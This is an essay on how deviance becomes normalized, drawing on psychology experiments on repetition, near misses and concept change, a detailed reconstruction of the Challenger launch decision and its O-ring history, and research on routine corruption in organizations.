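In 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who check published data for signs of fabrication, began a series of posts alleging fraud in four papers that Gino had co-written, not including the 2009 paper. *Ted-talking purveyors of fake data who write books about lying and rule-breaking* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes their introduction. Harvard ran its own investigation. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article from The Atlantic, its report of nearly 1,300 pages concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly"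 in the four papers. Bazerman writes in *Inside an Academic Scandal Excerpt*, from his 2025 book, that she continues to claim her innocence.

One of the four is a 2012 paper which claimed that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the beginning instead of the end. FORRT's *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* lists the paper as retracted and includes a failed 2020 replication. Ethics Unwrapped describes substantial evidence of fraud in two of the paper's studies, one linked to Gino and the other to Dan Ariely, who also denies wrongdoing. Ariely also co-wrote the penny-jar study with Garrett and the reanalysis of the dots experiments with Reeck. The allegation about the 2012 paper does not extend to those experiments, but it makes replication by other teams more valuable.

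The most direct evidence on the 2009 paper is a failed replication. In a February 2025 message on Many Co-Authors, Bazerman writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims." His message there about a 2010 paper on ethical judgment, which he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu, is nearly identical. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports that its main analysis, specified in advance, also did not reproduce that paper's result.

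The test of approvals in the 2009 paper's second study is based on 200 decisions, although 74 people deciding twice make only 148. This may be a slip, and the difference between the groups would still be too large to attribute to chance with 148 decisions, but checking would require the raw data.

These four studies are weak evidence until somebody else reproduces them. A failed replication does not prove that the original data were false, or that gradual change never impairs an auditor's judgment.

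### Reading about the same wrong again

Daniel Effron's evidence on repetition doesn't depend on Gino's data. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found that people judged a wrong as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it. The wrongs included business misconduct, sharing fake news and everyday offenses.

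Participants in those experiments saw the descriptions again within minutes. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether the effect lasts in ordinary life. For 15 days, they texted news headlines to 607 Americans, including some about corporate wrongs such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants received a small payment for replying to each message with a rating of their interest. On the 16th day, they rated eight headlines they had received and eight new ones from 0 to 100, where 100 meant extremely unethical.

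The familiar wrongs averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. This difference of 1.45 points is a standardized effect of 0.12 (the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 became more lenient and 45 became harsher. In comparable laboratory experiments, the drop was about 3 points, or 0.25 in standardized terms.

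Each further repetition mattered less. Pillai and colleagues fitted a curve in which the rating falls by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views. That implies a fall of about 0.6 points between the first view and the second, and about 2.2 points between the first and the sixteenth. A decline this small will not turn outrage into approval, and the familiar wrongs still scored 79 out of 100 after two weeks of text messages.

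Fading anger seems to be the main cause. Participants felt less angry about the familiar wrongs, and those who felt less angry judged them less harshly. Participants also found familiar wrongs less unusual, which explained a smaller part of the drop in harshness. They gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the correlations cannot show which feeling or belief came first. Better evidence is that the repetition effect disappeared when Effron instructed people to judge by reason instead of emotion. A reviewer who checks each case against a written rule may therefore hold a steadier standard than one who relies on how shocked she feels.

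Repetition can also make a wrong seem notorious, which ought to increase condemnation. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, told participants that each wrong they had seen before had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer made their judgments more lenient. Without such a strong signal of notoriety, the leniency returned. The online supplement reports two further experiments, with 1,003 and 807 participants. Ratings fell by 1.87 points when each repeated headline came from a different news outlet and by 3.09 points when a different social media user had shared it each time.

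In the second of those experiments, Brady and Effron asked some participants to imagine that friends and coworkers would see their ratings, which they expected to weaken the effect. Ratings fell by 3.92 points among these participants and by 2.25 among those who expected privacy, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Imagining an audience did not keep participants' standards from slipping, though a real audience might have a different effect.

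The moral repetition effect is small but has appeared many times, often in preregistered analyses. Effron was an author each time, though, so fully independent replication would help. The experiments also repeat the same wrong rather than a worse one, so they show that a wrong feels less bad on a second encounter, but not that people who have grown used to a minor wrong will accept a more serious one.

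### A boundary that moves with what people see

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues studied how people's use of a category changes when examples of it become rare. In one experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it or offered them money to stay consistent.

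Levari and colleagues then asked participants to act as an ethics board and decide which research proposals to allow. Some proposals were clearly acceptable, some clearly unethical and many ambiguous. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved before.

So the standard became stricter. Normalization of deviance would require the reverse, with people who see many serious violations no longer counting mild ones as violations. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants did call fewer of the borderline dots blue, but the researchers did not run that version with research proposals. Allen Parducci had come closer in the 1960s, when he asked students to rate lists of misdeeds. The students judged the same petty offenses more leniently when the rest of the list was nasty than when it was mild.

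This research supports the claim that people judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen, but the effect doesn't depend on small steps. The dots experiment gave the same result when blue dots suddenly became rare. An inspector who moves from a careful factory to a careless one might therefore relax her standard within weeks, even though she never saw the second factory decline. The same mechanism would make her stricter if she moved back.

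People judging the dots might see the same colors and only be using the word "blue" differently. Whether their perception or their use of the word has changed matters less on an ethics board, where changing the label on a proposal changes whether the study goes ahead.

### Lucky escapes

People who approve risky work often learn how it turned out, and a good outcome can make the decision look sound. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The story had three endings:

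- The spacecraft worked without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favorable position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in an unfavorable position, and the mission failed.

Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much worse after the failure. Equal ratings for the first two outcomes are not in themselves a mistake, since he made the same decisions in both, but by that reasoning he deserved the same rating after the failure. If participants instead wanted to penalize him for ignoring a flaw that proved to be real, they should have rated him lower after the near miss as well.

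Dillon and Tinsley also ran a simulation in which participants operated a rover on Mars and decided whether to keep driving when a storm threatened to damage it. Those who knew that earlier drives in such conditions had ended safely were more willing to take the risk. In their later research with Matthew Cronin, people who learned that a house had escaped damage in earlier hurricanes by luck were less likely to buy flood insurance for it.

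A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, so becoming a little less worried can be reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows roughly how much less. Suppose an engineer thinks a flaw is equally likely to be minor or serious. A minor flaw causes trouble on 2 percent of flights and a serious one on 20 percent. Half of the spacecraft that run into trouble survive by luck. The chance of losing a spacecraft is 1 percent if the flaw is minor and 10 percent if it is serious, so the engineer's starting estimate is the average, 5.5 percent.

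Now one spacecraft comes through safely, and the engineer learns nothing else. That outcome had a 99 percent chance if the flaw is minor and a 90 percent chance if it is serious. The probability that the flaw is serious falls from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 47.6 percent. The new estimate of the risk is

0.524 × 1% + 0.476 × 10% ≈ 5.3%.

One safe flight has lowered the estimate by about a fifth of a percentage point, and it would take 15 safe flights in a row to halve it. The result is very different when the engineer knows whether the flaw caused trouble.

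| What the engineer learns about one flight | Chance of this if the flaw is minor | Chance of this if the flaw is serious | New estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft survived | 99% | 90% | 5.3% |
| The flaw caused no trouble | 98% | 80% | 5.0% |
| The flaw caused trouble, and the spacecraft survived by luck | 1% | 10% | 9.2% |
| The flaw caused trouble, and the spacecraft failed | 1% | 10% | 9.2% |

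In this example, a near miss should raise the estimated risk by two-thirds, as much as a disaster should. The difference between them is luck, which is not evidence about the flaw. Other starting numbers would change the percentages, but trouble from the flaw would still be evidence of higher risk.

The experiments mostly measured ratings and choices rather than probabilities, so we can compare their results with the calculation mainly by direction. Participants who rated the manager treated the third row like the second. The rover and hurricane experiments are an even clearer test because the researchers told participants how likely the damage was. One lucky escape should not change the estimate of someone who trusts that figure, yet it changed what people chose. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people made riskier choices because the same probability had come to feel less dangerous, rather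 than because they had revised the probability.

One safe outcome justifies only a small correction to the stated risk, as the first row of the table shows, even if a participant reasonably distrusts that figure and treats the escape as a sign that experts had exaggerated the danger. A correction that small should change the decisions only of people who were already close to indifferent.

People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk after a near miss that looked like a disaster that had not happened, but took more precautions when it included signs that a disaster had almost happened. The same flight can fit either description, as NASA's engineers found when O-ring seals came back damaged from space shuttle flights that had ended safely.

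### People who judge alone

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged alone, with nobody arguing with them and no superior who had already announced a decision. An auditor who rejects an inflated estimate in the laboratory gives up a few cents, whereas a junior employee who refuses to sign may lose a career. Rank could make the effects worse by silencing people who have noticed a problem. But a group might do better than its average member if one person remembers the old standard and is free to speak.

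An older experiment suggests how a group can preserve a false standard. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but people who judge it alone typically report a few inches of movement. Jacobs and Campbell planted assistants who claimed it moved about 15 inches, then replaced them one at a time with real participants, and later replaced those participants too. Participants who didn't know where the exaggerated estimates came from kept giving them for several generations after the last assistant had left. The estimates shrank with each generation, because newcomers relied partly on what they saw themselves.

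The experiments also lack deadlines. The people who rated the space-mission manager were not under the time pressure he faced. The text-message experiment lasted about two weeks, while a practice in an organization can develop over years.

Researchers have partly addressed only one of these omissions, the lack of experts. NASA staff and contractors took part in the study of the space-mission manager, and Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found similar effects among people with different levels of experience with hazards. So knowing about spacecraft or hurricanes was not enough to keep people from being reassured by luck. But these experts read short stories with a known outcome. At work, they would also have had test results, colleagues to consult and formal rules about when to stop, any of which could have corrected the mistake or helped to justify it.

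## The Challenger launch decision

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's official inquiry, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), found that the seals had failed in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage these seals in flight. The people who approved the launch did so despite having years of test results, experienced colleagues and written rules about when to stop.

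The inquiry published memos, review charts and testimony in enough detail for a reader to follow the official reasoning from one flight to the next.

### The joint and its seals

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters. Thiokol built each booster's casing in four main steel segments, and crews at the launch site in Florida joined them at three "field joints". At each joint, a tongue on one segment fitted into a U-shaped slot on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint one behind the other. Putty was supposed to keep the hot gas away from the rings.

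When the rocket ignited, rising pressure was meant to squeeze the air between the putty and the primary O-ring and force the ring into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary O-ring was a backup. The joint between the casing and the nozzle also had a primary and a secondary ring.

The secondary ring was a less dependable backup than it looked. In 1977, Thiokol filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other instead of closing, which engineers called "joint rotation." As the gap opened, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. In August 1985, Thiokol estimated that the ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal after that, and had only a slight chance of sealing after 330 milliseconds.

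The primary O-ring therefore had to seal quickly, and cold made the rubber respond more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared pushing a cold O-ring into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed slowly, gas might get past it after the secondary ring was no longer a reliable backup.

### How erosion became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas even to touch the O-rings. The official wording changed as tests and flights proved them wrong.

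| Date | What engineers had found | Wording in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | The joint opens under pressure | "completely unacceptable" (Marshall engineers, on Thiokol's defense of the design) |
| December 1982 | The secondary ring may not work as a backup | "single-failure point" |
| March 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint on one flight | "not a constraint to future launches" |
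| February 1985 | Hot gas past the primary rings of two field joints | "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| August 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed | "safe to continue flying existing design" |
| January 23, 1986 | Tests of a better seal still under way | "problem is considered closed" |

The first row comes from engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Leon Ray, who wrote the 1979 memo, had recommended a redesign in 1977. In a 1978 memo, he called proper sealing "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. So some engineers objected to the joint before the shuttle had made any successful flights that could reassure people.

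In November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the first O-ring damage in flight, and nobody mentioned it at the headquarters Flight Readiness Review for the next mission. Flight Readiness Reviews were the main formal check on safety. Thiokol certified its boosters to the project managers at Marshall, who reported to the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Texas. NASA headquarters held the final review.

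In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundancy, to Criticality 1, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that even after the change they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but extreme cases.

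A flight in February 1984 eroded O-rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with a simulated loss of 0.095 inches still sealed. Headquarters approved the next launch on that basis, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement." The original design had allowed for no erosion, but some was now permitted, with a margin of about 5 percent between the worst predicted damage and the damage a ring had survived in the test.

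One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the joint damage worse. Before each flight, crews pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty. During the flight, these holes focused hot gas into jets that struck the rings. Crews raised the pressure of the field-joint test from 50 pounds per square inch in the early flights to 200 by February 1984, because the putty could hide a bad ring at lower pressure. The Commission's records list one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, and field-joint damage or heating on 6 of the next 15. Thiokol and NASA knew the higher pressure could increase erosion, but they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

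### The cold flight and the launch constraint

The flight of January 24, 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal" along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of the other.

Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but recommended accepting the risk. It also described the weather before the flight that leaked as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem improbable. Marshall's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, presented an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature at the next level of review. By the headquarters review, the O-ring material had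 been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the problem as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the 1984 approval.

Thiokol then tested how well the rubber stayed in contact with a metal surface that was moving away from it. The joint needed its backup seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

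The most alarming evidence yet came from a nozzle joint on an April 1985 flight. Thiokol took the joint apart in June and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the 0.090 inches it had once given as the maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded too, but it held. Mulloy explained that the old maximum assumed the primary ring would seal, and he blamed a weak leak test for failing to detect that this one couldn't.

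Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal order that should stop flights until someone resolves a problem or gives a sufficient reason why it will not recur. He then waived it for each of the next seven flights, ending with Challenger's last mission. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant managers had to examine the latest damage and confirm that it was "within our experience base." On that interpretation, the constraint required a discussion at each review but did not stop flights. But the Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any of the review briefings, and the program managers above Marshall did not know about them.

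By then, some Thiokol engineers were badly worried. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that if the same problem occurred in a field joint, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball," and that the result could be a loss of human life. Thiokol set up a task force in August, but the engineers on it soon complained of delays. In October, one of their managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!"

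In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no new seal was ready to fly. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the task force, listed 17 reasons for closing it. When William Rogers, who chaired the inquiry, asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system recorded the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

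### The teleconference

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F. The engineers asked for a conference call with Marshall, and by 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida were on the line.

Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that the primary rings would seal more slowly in the cold, perhaps too slowly for the secondary rings to back them up. Lund presented the recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his view, and Kilminster supported the engineers.

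Mulloy objected that the data didn't change the reasons for accepting the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said people had taken the remark out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

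Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease and Thompson with a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers voted for launch without polling the engineers.

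Lund later explained how his position had shifted. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not. He did not realize this had changed until days later.

When the line reopened, Kilminster said that Thiokol had reassessed the data, found them inconclusive, and now recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida after the call ended. He had already told them that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight in conditions for which the motor was not qualified. Nobody told the launch director or the two program managers above Marshall that Thiokol had objected.

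### The undamaged flights

During the call, someone pointed out that an October 1985 flight had also leaked hot gas, at 75°F, so the cold did not seem to explain the leak at 53°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but when his listeners asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

The managers were comparing only flights with damage, so they couldn't tell how often cold or warm flights escaped it. Field joints had shown erosion, leaks or heating on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Temperature seemed to make little difference because damage occurred across this whole range.

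The picture changes when the other flights are added, using the joint temperatures that the Rogers Commission published:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with inspected boosters | Flights with field-joint damage or heating |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The Commission counts 20 warm flights instead of 19, apparently because it included the fourth mission, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Leaving that flight out raises the rate for warm flights only from 15 to 16 percent.

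If temperature had no effect and seven of the 23 flights were damaged at random, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven is about 1 in 250 (35 in 8,855). This somewhat overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the dividing line between 63 and 66°F was chosen after looking at the results.

The leak test also complicates the link between cold and damage, because all four cold flights took place after the field-joint test pressure had reached 200 pounds per square inch. Some of their damage may have come from holes in the putty. But the link still appears in the smaller set of 15 flights tested at that pressure, where all four cold flights had field-joint damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

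The nozzle joints also complicated the engineers' argument. They showed damage or heating on all four cold flights, but on nine of the 19 warm flights too, so anyone who combined the data for both kinds of joint would have seen many problems in warm weather. The argument was clearest for the field joints, whose secondary seals also worried the engineers most.

Even a complete graph would have left much uncertainty about the next morning. The Commission put the joint temperature at launch at 31°F, 22 degrees below anything in the flight record. A logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula for probabilities, can extend the trend to 31°F. Fitted to the 138 primary field-joint rings on these 23 flights, nine of which had damage, it gives each ring about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F, 26 percent at 53°F and 80 percent at 31°F. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 31°F estimate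 runs from about 15 to 99 percent, and that interval assumes that the same curve holds in the cold and that the rings fail independently.

Damage to a primary ring does not always destroy a shuttle, so Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) also estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F, and said that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to around 2 percent. Their distribution for the uncertainty in the 31°F estimate had a median of at least 13 percent and a mean of at least 16 percent. The mean is higher because the distribution has a long tail of higher probabilities. The University of Waterloo has used their article to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

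The estimate also means that Challenger might well have survived. If the true risk was close to 13 percent, about seven in eight launches in such weather would have succeeded. Had Challenger survived, NASA would have had a successful flight at 31°F on record, and the engineers would have found it even harder to argue for a limit of 53°F.

Nobody at the teleconference had such a number. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes qualitative safety assessments for the shuttle as a whole, with calculations only for certain subsystems. The managers therefore asked Boisjoly for a kind of evidence that their own organization did not routinely produce. But the data for the table above existed, and the Rogers Commission faulted both NASA and Thiokol for never analyzing them.

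### Damage as a safety margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the reasoning officials had used to accept the earlier flights. They noted that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and said they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, so that it can cope with hidden flaws or unusual traffic. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint.

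That objection also applies to Thiokol's final recommendation. During the break in the teleconference, its managers concluded that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal. Cutting rubber from a ring in the laboratory can show how much damage the ring survives, but not how much damage a flight at 31°F will cause or whether a cold ring will move in time to seal the joint.

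The formula for predicting erosion was no better. Feynman found that its estimate of how much rubber would be lost at a given heat came from a line fitted to data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising even if the rest of the calculation was right. The strength of the gas jets was also unpredictable, since it depended on holes in the putty.

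Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. This is somewhat unfair to NASA, because a successful flight is weak evidence of safety, while surviving a shot is no evidence at all if the player spins the cylinder each time. But flights that returned with burned seals were near misses and should have made officials more worried.

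Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine that NASA wanted to certify. Managers later applied the rule to separate parts, and then allowed turbine blades to run for as long as the first cracked blades had run when inspectors found the cracks. Some argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. This second example makes it less likely that a few careless people in the booster program were to blame for the O-ring decisions. However, Feynman went looking for such examples after an accident and did not compare NASA with a safer organization.

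Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets had actually failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

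### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on the normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan asks why capable people kept approving flights despite years of this evidence. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules under pressure. After studying the documents and interviewing participants, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was safe enough. Barkett and colleagues contrast her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of breaking a safety rule and knowingly take the risk.

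Vaughan's explanation begins with the working group of NASA and Thiokol engineers and managers who dealt with the joint. In the cycle she describes, a test or flight produced a sign of danger, and the group officially acknowledged it. Engineers then examined the evidence and found a reason to think the joint would still hold. The group formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became a precedent, so the next case of erosion looked like something engineers had already studied. She calls the result a work-group culture, a shared way of interpreting the evidence that no member had to impose on the others.

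The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look in a table. After some flights came back with damage, the next ones had none. The cold of January 1985 seemed a freak event. By the middle of that year, damaged seals had become so common that another one seemed routine.

In Vaughan's account, production pressure shaped this culture from outside. NASA had promised frequent and affordable flights, and everyone in the program had learned to work within a tight budget and schedule. This pressure existed even before the joint did. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 although the company ranked fourth on design, development and verification, because its cost advantage outweighed the technical criticisms. Under such conditions, flying while looking for a better seal seemed like ordinary engineering, and grounding the shuttle required a special justification.

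Structural secrecy then kept outsiders from correcting the group, even if nobody meant to conceal anything. Each level of review received a shorter summary, as when the briefing shrank from 18 pages to one chart, and people who knew less about the joint had to rely on the conclusions of people who knew more. On the night of the teleconference, people in Florida and Alabama heard Thiokol change its recommendation, but over the telephone they could not see the engineers who still disagreed.

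Vaughan also applies this argument to the teleconference. In her account, Marshall's managers followed their usual rules in a situation that was new to them. They routinely demanded numbers for any technical claim, whichever side it favored. Boisjoly offered an observation about black grease and a judgment that conditions were moving "away from goodness." By the group's standards that was a poor argument, and it contradicted Thiokol's earlier statements that the joint was an acceptable risk.

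Some of the testimony fits this explanation well. Mulloy agreed that the limit on acceptable damage had risen as the damage got worse, which he probably would not have admitted so readily if he had thought of it as cheating. Even Boisjoly said that the laboratory evidence about the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. He too had accepted damaged seals, as long as the damage stayed within the range seen on earlier flights.

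### Managers who knew, or should have known

The Rogers Commission explained the launch mainly as a failure of decision-making and communication. It found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." It thought top officials would probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, sums up the case against the managers as one that they "had known (or should have known)" of the danger. Vaughan and her critics disagree about whether the managers actually knew, which this wording leaves open, since managers who only should have known may have been sincere but negligent.

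Boisjoly and McDonald put more weight on what the managers had heard. Six months earlier, Lund had received Boisjoly's warning about a loss of life. On the night of the decision, engineers told the managers directly that the cold might disable both seals, and McDonald told NASA that the motor wasn't qualified for such temperatures. Both engineers thought the managers had chosen to override a known danger. Boisjoly still testified that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and that these managers had been under great pressure. He later complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organization had adequately rethought its approach to risk.

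The claim that managers followed the rules also needs a qualification. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint, and he maintained that the teleconference had not violated any launch rule and that he therefore did not need to report it to his superiors. But NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager at Johnson, and the Rogers Commission found that this had not happened. The program manager was therefore unaware of the constraint partly because of structural secrecy and partly because someone, deliberately or not, failed to make a required report.

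Vaughan is more convincing about what the managers believed than about whether they should have believed it. No witness admitted to thinking that Challenger would probably be lost, and managers who expected a disaster would have had little to gain from launching. But all the witnesses testified after seven people had died, and each had reasons to remember the night in a particular way. Managers could also have thought a disaster was unlikely while knowing they were taking a larger risk than usual.

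### Drift, and then a jump

Stepwise drift best describes the years before the teleconference. Between 1981 and 1985, officials accepted erosion of a primary O-ring, then hot gas leaking past it and heat reaching the secondary ring, and finally a nozzle joint in which only the secondary ring had worked. They often justified accepting a new problem by citing one they had already accepted.

The damage did not increase so steadily. The deepest erosion ever found in a field joint was 0.053 inches, on the second flight, in 1981. The group also did not start from a shared standard, since Ray and his colleagues had called for a redesign in the 1970s. One could argue that the decisive mistake was the early choice to keep a joint that did not work as intended, and that the later approvals followed from it.

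The last decision is also hard to describe as another small step. By 1985 the working standard was to stay within the range of earlier flights, and Thiokol's engineers applied it when they recommended a limit of 53°F. Launching at 31°F was far outside that range. Mulloy disagreed because the written launch rules set no minimum for the joint, and he regarded 53°F as a new restriction. Earlier drift helps explain his view, but it doesn't explain why Thiokol gave up its limit within half an hour. That is easier to attribute to the customer's displeasure, the late hour and the reversed burden of proof.

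Nobody can test for a slippery-slope effect here, because there was no comparison group that saw all the evidence at once. Some officials outside the working group later said they would have acted differently with fuller information. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the concern, and NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982. Their answers suggest that people seeing all the evidence for the first time would have been stricter, but the officials gave those answers knowing that the launch had ended in disaster.

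On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the earlier damage to the field, nozzle and igniter joints, so headquarters saw much of the history at once. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight, but headquarters let the shuttle keep flying. This decision weakens the idea that only people who had gradually become used to the damage could accept it. However, the briefing is an imperfect test of that idea, because the people presenting the history had already concluded that it was safe to fly.

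## Other organizations in which rule-breaking became routine

Vaughan built her theory from one disaster at one agency. Other researchers have asked how rule-breaking becomes routine in pharmacies, shipping companies and military units. Some describe people who do wrong and learn to excuse it, while others describe people who make reasonable adjustments and do not realize that the work has become dangerous.

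### Corruption that newcomers learn

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand describe three mutually reinforcing processes to explain why corruption often outlasts the people who start it. Institutionalization turns a corrupt act into ordinary procedure, rationalization supplies justifications for it, and socialization teaches newcomers to see it as permissible or even desirable.

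The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* gives Anand's example of a national pharmacy. An official there knew that Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, denied 10 percent of claims by mistake and did not correct the errors. The official had the company submit every tenth claim twice instead of disputing the denials, reasoning that it was taking only what it was owed. The practice continued after the official left, and the clerk who entered the duplicates did not know why she was doing it.

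Such a routine can get worse without anyone making a new decision. For example, a pharmacy with 100 valid claims might submit 110. If Medicare wrongly denies a tenth of them, it pays for 99, close to the 100 it owes, even though ten of the claims were false. If Medicare then fixes its errors, the same routine gets the pharmacy paid for all 110.

The official introduced this practice at the pharmacy all at once, not by small steps. Ashforth and Anand's theory better explains how corruption lasts than how it grows. Jenkins and Delbridge, who extended the theory, studied a company where employees had accepted lying as part of the job since the company was founded. So even if everyone in an organization accepts a bad practice, an investigator cannot conclude from this that it developed gradually.

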